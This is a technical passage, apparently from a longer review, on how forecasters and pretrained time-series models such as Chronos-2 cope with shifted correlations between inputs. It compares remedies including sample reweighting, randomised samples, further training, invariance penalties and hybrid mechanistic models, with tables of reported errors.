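The forecaster, the classifier and the error estimates each need separate data, so the method requires a fairly large number of new outcomes.

Fries and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second set of weights, which favour inputs common in both the old and the new data. The table gives the percentage increase in root mean squared error that remained after each kind of weighting.

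| Target | Weighted to resemble | Later years | New sites | Hottest sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water loss | Training inputs | 14.1 | 7.5 | 21.1 |
| Water loss | Shared inputs | 13.5 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Carbon uptake | Training inputs | 13.5 | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| Carbon uptake | Shared inputs | 12.0 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Net carbon exchange | Training inputs | 9.1 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Net carbon exchange | Shared inputs | 7.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

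With both kinds of weighting, the estimated change in the relationship for water loss is largest at the hottest sites. For carbon uptake at those sites, the estimate is 2.4 or 8.0 per cent, depending on the weighting. Chance variation between the random data splits would produce a far smaller difference. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore not reliable evidence that one relationship changed more than another. Fries and colleagues also tried weighting the training data to resemble the new inputs, which would be the most relevant comparison for someone using the forecaster now, but the weights were too large and unstable to use.

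Reweighting is particularly weak after a correlation shift because it discards the cases where the damage is greatest. Suppose the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0, the old and new datasets are the same size, and the classifier is perfect. Step 2 then discards about 54 per cent of the new cases. If the target is *x*₁ plus noise and the forecaster weights its inputs equally, the discarded cases contain about 94 per cent of its excess error. Their average excess error is about 0.88, compared with about 0.06 for the remaining cases.

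The builder should therefore report the error on the discarded cases separately. If the forecaster had divided the effect wrongly between the inputs, we would expect a low error on the shared cases and a high error on the discarded ones. But the same pattern could also arise if the relationship had changed only for the discarded combinations of inputs, and the training period has no outcomes for those combinations that could rule this out.

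## Reducing the dependence

If the training period has no outcomes for some combinations of inputs, the most direct remedy is to collect those outcomes. Where that is impossible, a builder has to make better use of the existing records or draw on knowledge from other sources.

### A few randomised samples

Least squares estimates how to divide an effect between two inputs from the samples in which they differ. For standardised inputs, the squared difference averages 2 if they are independent but only 0.02 if their correlation is 0.99. One sample with independently randomised inputs therefore provides as much information about how to divide the effect as a hundred samples with that correlation.

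Suppose a builder replaces 20 of 200 ordinary samples with randomised ones. The correlation in the combined data falls from 0.99 to 0.89. At a test correlation of 0, the factor that multiplies *s*²/*n* in the least-squares formula falls from about 100 to about 10. The table gives results for other shares of randomised samples, with a noise variance of 1.

| Share of 200 samples randomised | Correlation in the combined data | Multiplier | Excess error at test correlation 0 |
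|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 100.5 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 50.8 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 17.3 | 0.087 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 9.7 | 0.049 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 5.4 | 0.027 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 | 0.010 |

The first few samples help most. With only two, the true average is nearer 0.30 than 0.25, because both samples may happen to have similar inputs. A builder who can choose the input values can do better than by randomising them. A sample with inputs of 1.5 and −1.5 has a squared difference of 9, so it is as useful as four or five randomised samples, provided the true effects are linear.

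Randomising an input can be expensive or impossible. An electricity supplier that sets some evening prices at random will lose money on some of those evenings, and nobody can randomise the weather. A simulator can sometimes replace the real experiment. Clark and colleagues, for example, varied carbon dioxide at random in a simulator to retrain their climate emulator.

Randomised samples help less when a cause is missing or badly measured. In the earlier noisy-cause example, suppose *x*₂ is independent of the true cause in a tenth of the samples. With unlimited data, the weight on *x*₂ falls only from 0.51 to 0.34, because *x*₂ still improves predictions in the other nine-tenths. The excess error at a test correlation of 0 falls from 0.63 to 0.38, compared with 0.20 for a forecaster that uses only the reading. Fitting to the randomised samples alone would also reach 0.20 with plenty of them,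 but with 20 samples and a noise variance of 1, uncertainty in the weights raises the excess to about 0.34.

### Further training for a pretrained forecaster

Users of a pretrained forecaster who have no experiment of their own can simulate one. Bai tried this on Chronos-2, which had produced confounded results in the audit. He trained it further on 3,000 simulated series in which the control varied independently of the common cause. The training used the ordinary forecasting objective and took five to eight minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

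The results depended on the choice of training series. In the first version, every control had an effect between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model then predicted an effect of 0.24 for controls that had none. Adding series with zero and negative effects removed this error for forecasts that followed randomised histories. Training on series that supplied only past values of the common cause closed 85 per cent of the confounding gap when the forecaster also received only past values, but only 44 per cent when it received future values too. Mixing these series with ones that included future values closed about 80 per cent of the gap in both settings.

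The model's ordinary forecasts then got worse. On 200 hourly series from M4, a public forecasting benchmark, its average error rose by 47 per cent. The median rose by only 10 per cent, so the error on some series must have risen much more. A bug in the evaluation code initially hid these increases.

*Replay*, a common way to stop a network from forgetting its earlier training, mixes some of the old kind of data into the new. Bai tried replay with real series first, and then with artificial curves from KernelSynth, a generator that Chronos's developers had used for pretraining. He also tried *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

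| Further training of Chronos-2 | Gap closed, past values only | Gap closed, future values supplied | Rise in average error | Rise in median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 78% | 82% | 47% | 10% |
| All weights, replaying real series | 67% | 70% | 32% | 23% |
| All weights, replaying KernelSynth series | 83% | 82% | 10% | 11% |
| Low-rank | 57% | 62% | 17% | 12% |
| Low-rank, replaying KernelSynth series | 54% | 63% | 1% | 2% |

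The last version also used more replay and a faster learning rate. It met the target Bai had set in advance of closing at least half of each gap while raising the error by no more than 5 per cent. Across three random seeds, it closed the gaps by 52 and 61 per cent on average. Bai found this version after trying about twenty others on the same tests, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

Bai concludes that the loss of accuracy came from leaving out the pretraining data. The table supports this for the average error, which KernelSynth replay cut from 47 to 10 per cent. But the median error hardly changed until he combined replay with low-rank adaptation, so forgetting caused by the missing data does not seem to explain the whole loss.

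The smaller gap is also less of an improvement than it looks. With only past values of the common cause, the low-rank version lowered the estimate after linked histories from 1.72 to 1.46 and raised the estimate after randomised ones from 0.75 to 1.01. The true effect is 1, so half of the reduction came from correcting an estimate that had been too low after randomised histories. After linked histories, the model was still about as wrong as least squares, which gave 1.42. It also predicted an effect of 0.41 for a control that had none, down from 0.47. Training all the weights lowered that false effect to 0.25.

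Some of the benefit carried over to other data. Training all the weights on linear simulations reduced the gap in a nonlinear one from 0.58 to 0.02 when the model received past values of the common cause. But on the DoTime benchmark, the share of effects predicted in the right direction rose only from 68 to 71 per cent, still below the 77 per cent of an uncorrected regression. The low-rank version did much worse with large changes. When the control moved by four standard deviations, this version closed only 34 per cent of the gap with past values and 17 per cent with future ones. TiRex-2 improved less than Chronos-2, closing 29 to 42 per cent of its gaps after one round of training.

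Bai also tested repairs that need no training, and none came close to halving both gaps. Adding random noise to the history closed 6 per cent of the gap with past values and 34 per cent of the gap with future values. Giving the model eight extra series from a randomised simulation closed 22 per cent of the first gap but widened the second. These examples made the model respond more strongly to the control after a randomised history, but hardly changed its response after a linked one. Marking the planned values as an intervention had almost no effect on the first gap and also widened the second.

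No version of Chronos-2 matched the true effect in both physical test rigs. Training all the weights raised its weak response in the wind tunnel to about 0.7 times the true effect, but made it overshoot in the light tunnel, at 1.6 to 2.1 times. The low-rank version gave 0.4 to 0.6 times the true effect in the wind tunnel and 1.2 to 1.5 times in the light tunnel. A planner who needs to know how much an outcome will change still has to compare the forecast with at least one real experiment.

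### Reweighting the existing records

A builder who cannot collect new data can give more weight to the unusual combinations in the old data. Kuang and colleagues choose a weight *w* for each training sample so that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated in the weighted data. For inputs *j* and *k*, the remaining covariance is

*c*ⱼₖ = average(*w x*ⱼ*x*ₖ) − average(*w x*ⱼ) × average(*w x*ₖ).

The method minimises the weighted sum of squared forecast errors while keeping the sum of the squared *c*ⱼₖ below a limit. It also limits the size of the regression coefficients, keeps the average sample weight near 1 and prevents the weights from becoming too uneven. It alternates between adjusting the sample weights and the coefficients.

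*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* finds the weights with a classifier instead:

1. Make an artificial data set by drawing each input separately at random from its recorded values. This keeps each input's distribution but removes the correlations.
2. Train a classifier to estimate *q*, the probability that a sample is artificial.
3. Give each real sample a weight of *q*/(1 − *q*), and scale the weights to average 1.
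4. Fit the forecaster to the real samples with these weights.

Both methods address models of the wrong form. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* shows that if a model omits an effect no larger than δ, the fitted coefficients can be off by up to δ/γ even with unlimited data, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. For two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, γ is 0.1, so the error in the coefficients can reach 10δ. If reweighting removes the correlation and keeps the variances at 1, γ is 1 and the error is at most δ.

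If the model has the right form, reweighting makes it worse, because ordinary least squares already has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased method when the noise is independent with equal variance. Uneven weights reduce the *effective sample size*, which is *n* divided by the average squared weight when the weights average 1. For example, in 200 samples from a mixture where *x*₂ equals *x*₁ nine times out of ten, giving the exceptions a weight of 9 and the rest 1/9 lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.1 but also cuts the effective sample size to about 25.

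A pair of correlated Gaussian inputs is harder to reweight because so few samples break the correlation. The weights that would make the inputs fully independent have infinite variance once the correlation reaches 0.5. In practice, reweighting either relies on a handful of samples or removes only part of the correlation.

Kuang and colleagues tested their reweighted regression on simulated data with ten inputs, five of which were causes of the target. The target also included a product of three causes, which the linear forecasters could not represent. Biased selection made one of the other inputs correlated with the target. The forecasters were trained on 2,000 samples with a bias rate of 1.7 and tested at rates from −3 to 3. The average root mean squared error was 0.514 for least squares and 0.473 for the reweighted regression. Reweighting reduced the standard deviation of the error across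 test rates much more, from 0.090 to 0.012.

Reweighting helped mainly when the correlation was reversed in the test data. When the test bias rate was above 1.3, so that the correlation resembled the one in training, reweighting did worse than the standard methods. It also helped less when there were many inputs. With a training bias rate of 1.5, it reduced the error in the coefficients of non-causal inputs from 0.243 to 0.052 when there were 10 inputs, but only from 0.661 to 0.606 when there were 40.

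The results in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* depended on both correlation and sample size:

| Training samples | Training correlation | Average error, least squares | Average error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.173 | 1.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.476 | 1.225 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 1.382 | 1.385 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.574 | 1.269 |

With 500 samples, the extra noise cancelled the benefit. The improvements in the other rows are hard to explain, because the paper describes the omitted effect as a weighted sum of the inputs, which a linear regression would absorb into its coefficients with or without sample weights. The gains may depend on details that the paper leaves out.

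The real-data tests also give reweighting only moderate support. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* used 16 inputs to predict house prices in King County, Washington, training on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and testing on six construction periods up to 2015. Reweighting had the lowest average error, doing about as well as the other methods on the first two periods and clearly better on the last four. But year of construction was one of the inputs, and all the later houses were outside its training range, so the test does not isolate a change in correlation.

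Kuang and colleagues predicted air pollution from the weather in ten American states after training on one of them. Their method did worse than standard methods in states where the average weather was similar to the training state's, and better where it was very different. They chose the method's settings using data from four of the ten states. Someone building a forecaster for unknown conditions would not have such data.

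Neither method can correct for a missing or badly measured cause. Sample weights that depend only on the inputs do not change the average target for given inputs, so in the noisy-cause example the weighted regression still gives *x*₂ a coefficient of 0.51.

### Dropping one of two tied inputs

The simplest change to the inputs is to remove one of a correlated pair. Suppose again that the target is *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1, the training correlation is 0.99 and the builder has 200 observations. A forecaster that keeps both inputs has an expected excess error of 0.50 at a test correlation of 0. Dropping *x*₂ reduces this to 0.005, while dropping *x*₁ raises it to about 2. Removing an input therefore lowers the expected error only if the builder is more than 75% likely to keep *x*₁.

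In this example, choosing the input that fits the training data better picks the right one about 84 per cent of the time. The average excess error is then about 0.32, which is lower than 0.50, but the error is still large in about one data set in six. Knowledge of the mechanism is more reliable. Brenowitz and Bretherton relied on it when they removed the upper-air inputs from their convection network, although removing them later failed on another network.

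If both inputs are causes, neither is the right one to drop. When both true weights are 1, removing either input leaves an excess error of about 2 at a test correlation of 0, four times the excess error when both are kept.

### Relationships that hold in every environment

Training data sometimes come from several environments, such as regions or years, in which the correlation between inputs differs. A builder can then look for relationships that stay the same. In the noisy-cause example, the best weight on *x*₂ is 0.51 in an environment with a correlation of 0.9 and 0.13 in one with a correlation of 0.5. When the reading is the only input, its best weight is 0.8 in both. Comparing the two environments shows that *x*₂ is unreliable. If the correlation were 0.9 in both, the weight on *x*₂ would also be the same in both, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

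Invariant causal prediction, which found no stable inputs in the bicycle data, tests every set of inputs in this way and keeps only the inputs that appear in all the sets that pass. A missing cause can make every set fail, as in Zuo and Wang's example with causes *C*₁ and *C*₂. *C*₁ is unrecorded, and the average target for a given *C*₂ is *C*₂ plus the environment's mean of *C*₁, so it changes whenever that mean does.

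Other methods penalise instability instead of rejecting inputs. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes several. *Anchor regression* uses an outside variable that shifts the inputs, such as region or date. It splits the forecast error into the part this variable explains and the rest, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares, and larger values protect against larger shifts of the kind the outside variable caused in training. *DRIG* (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) starts from the error in a reference environment and adds a penalty for the extra error in the others. *Invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky develops in his thesis, looks for a transformation of the inputs after which the same predictor is best in every environment.

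A builder still has to choose the strength of the penalty, γ. On the bicycle data, Zuo and Wang tuned it by cross-validation over days and got 1 every time. With that value, anchor regression gave almost exactly the same error as least squares. Cross-validation selected no extra protection, apparently because the held-out days were too similar to the training days for it to reduce the error.

Arjovsky points out that no method can generalise out of distribution without assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. Invariance methods assume that the correlations that will fail in use have already varied between the training environments. They also need data on all the important causes, or a stable substitute for any that are missing. These conditions may often not hold, which would help explain why such methods did no better than ordinary training in Nastl and Hardt's comparison.

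### Choosing the inputs again in each new setting

A proxy that is harmful in one setting may be useful in another. Zuo and Wang propose a rule that decides whether to keep it from the new inputs alone, before any outcomes arrive:

1. Combine the data from all the training environments, and fit one forecaster for each possible set of inputs.
2. Measure the error of every forecaster in each training environment.
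3. Summarise the inputs in each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
4. Fit a small decision tree that chooses a forecaster from this summary, with the lowest possible average error.
5. In a new environment, compute the same summary and use the forecaster that the tree selects.

The regression weights stay fixed, and only the choice between forecasters changes. The rule does not need to know which inputs are causes.

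In the simulation with *C*₂ and the proxy *X*, the rule had an average squared error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both inputs. When the correlation between the inputs was the only summary the tree used, the error was 2.14. The rule also worked when the shifts in the training environments were half as large as those in the test. But if the training environments contained no shifts, the tree could not learn when the proxy fails, and the rule did no better than always using both inputs. With only five environments for each type of shift and very noisy outcomes, the rule had an error of 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always using both inputs.

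Zuo and Wang compared their rule with a regression in which every weight can vary with the summary. This more flexible method did better in the basic simulation, with an error of 1.81, but did worse than the rule when the data contained five or more irrelevant inputs or when the shifts during use went well beyond those in training.

The improvements on real data were smaller. For the bicycle rentals, the squared error was 35.1 for least squares, 33.8 for the rule and 30.4 for the more flexible regression. The version chosen there averaged several forecasters instead of selecting one. Zuo and Wang also predicted income from census records, treating each American state as an environment. A related method that gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 reduced the error only from 0.6165 to 0.6140, a small change compared with the differences between groups of states. The flexible regression was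 about as accurate, but with a simpler summary of the inputs, its error in Alaska was 24, compared with 0.8 for least squares. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

No rule of this kind can work for every shift. Zuo and Wang prove this with two environments that have identical input distributions. One adds extra noise to the missing cause *C*₁, and the other adds the same amount to the proxy *X*. Since *X* equals *C*₁ minus *C*₂ plus noise, both changes increase the variance of *X* equally and leave its covariance with *C*₂ unchanged. Their formulas give the following squared errors when the extra noise has a standard deviation of 4.

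| Where the extra noise enters | *C*₂ alone | *C*₂ and *X* |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cause *C*₁ | 18.4 | 6.3 |
| Proxy *X* | 2.4 | 5.0 |

A builder should keep *X* in the first case and drop it in the second, but the inputs are statistically identical in both. The same problem arises if the mean of *C*₁ or *X* moves by a given amount. Neither more unlabelled data nor a more complicated rule would help. Even a few outcomes could help, because the forecaster that uses only *C*₂ makes much larger errors in the first case. Without outcomes, the builder has to judge how likely each change is. Given the errors in the table, keeping *X* gives the lower expected error if the probability of the first case is above about 17 per cent.

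### Fixing part of the model in advance

Scientific knowledge can supply information that correlated data lack. Suppose theory gives a value for the weight on *x*₂, and the builder estimates only the weight on *x*₁. In the example with 200 observations and a training correlation of 0.99, an error of *c* in the assumed weight produces an excess error of about 2*c*² at a test correlation of 0. Plain least squares has an excess error of 0.50, so the assumed value helps if it is within about 0.5 of the truth. A rough physical estimate can be better than estimating both weights from the data, although a bad one adds an error that more data cannot remove.

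*Hybrid models* combine known equations with a neural network that corrects them. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, divide the rate at which a system changes into the part that would occur anyway and the part due to an intervention. Each part consists of a known equation plus a learned correction:

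rate of change = (equation + correction) + (equation + correction) × intervention.

In one example from Meir and colleagues, the equations describe a pendulum with all its mass at one point, but the data come from a solid rod. The model has to infer the pendulum's mass and length from its motion. The researchers first simulate many pendulums from the simple equations and train a network to recover these values. They then hold that network fixed and train the corrections on the real data, because a hybrid model trained all at once tends to ignore its equations and rely on the flexible part.

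Their second example is predicting the concentration of propofol, an anaesthetic, after a series of injections. They report that the hybrid model predicted better than a purely mechanistic or purely learned model, especially outside the training conditions. But the pendulum test changed the size of the intervention and the propofol test changed the characteristics of the patients, so neither isolated a change in the correlation between two inputs.

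The method also assumes that someone fixes the interventions in advance, regardless of the system's state. This excludes cases with a common source of spurious correlation, such as a doctor giving more of a drug when a patient gets worse. A flexible correction learns from the same correlated data as any other network, so it may divide an effect wrongly between inputs even if the equation had divided it well. The strongest evidence that structure helps with correlated inputs is probably the river-flow study by Wi and Steinschneider, in which tying water loss to evaporative demand reduced a network's dependence on temperature.

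### Making environments from a single data set

Yang and colleagues try to get some of the benefits of several environments from a single dataset. They assume that the target equals a causal rule plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the rule's predictions. The correct rule's average squared error must then be the same for low predictions as for high ones. A forecaster whose average squared error varies with its predictions violates this condition.

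To measure the violation, they sort the cases by predicted value. For each threshold *t*, let *p* be the share of cases with predictions up to *t*, *m* their mean squared error and *M* the mean squared error over all cases. The violation at *t* is

(*pm* − *pM*)².

For example, if *M* is 1.0 and the half of cases with the lowest predictions has a mean squared error of 0.8, the violation at the middle threshold is (0.4 − 0.5)², or 0.01. Training minimizes the usual error plus a penalty equal to the average violation over all thresholds. Each threshold acts as a synthetic environment that contains only the cases whose predictions fall below it.

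The penalty protects against changes in how often high and low predictions occur. The method can recover the causal rule itself only if the data meet a further condition. Yang and colleagues report that it recovered the rule in simulations that met their assumptions, and that its forecasts remained accurate when they changed variables that the target influences. They also combined the method with DRIG and tested the combination on data from experiments that alter genes in human cells. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, but it used the real experimental environments as well as the synthetic ones.

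The penalty cannot detect the faults in the simple Gaussian examples. In the noisy-cause example, the least-squares forecaster's error is independent of its prediction, so the penalty is zero even though the forecaster puts more than half its weight on a non-cause. The penalty is also zero for a forecaster that gives equal weight to two inputs when only one is a cause. Its mistake depends on the difference between the inputs, and its prediction depends on their sum, which is independent of that difference.

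The assumption about noise may also be wrong. If electricity demand is harder to predict when it is high, even the correct rule has larger errors at high predictions, and the penalty pushes the forecaster away from that rule. Yang and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether a constant error is consistent with the data, but passing it does not show that the forecaster uses the right inputs. Their synthetic environments only change how often the recorded combinations occur, so they cannot include a mild, dark January if the records have none.
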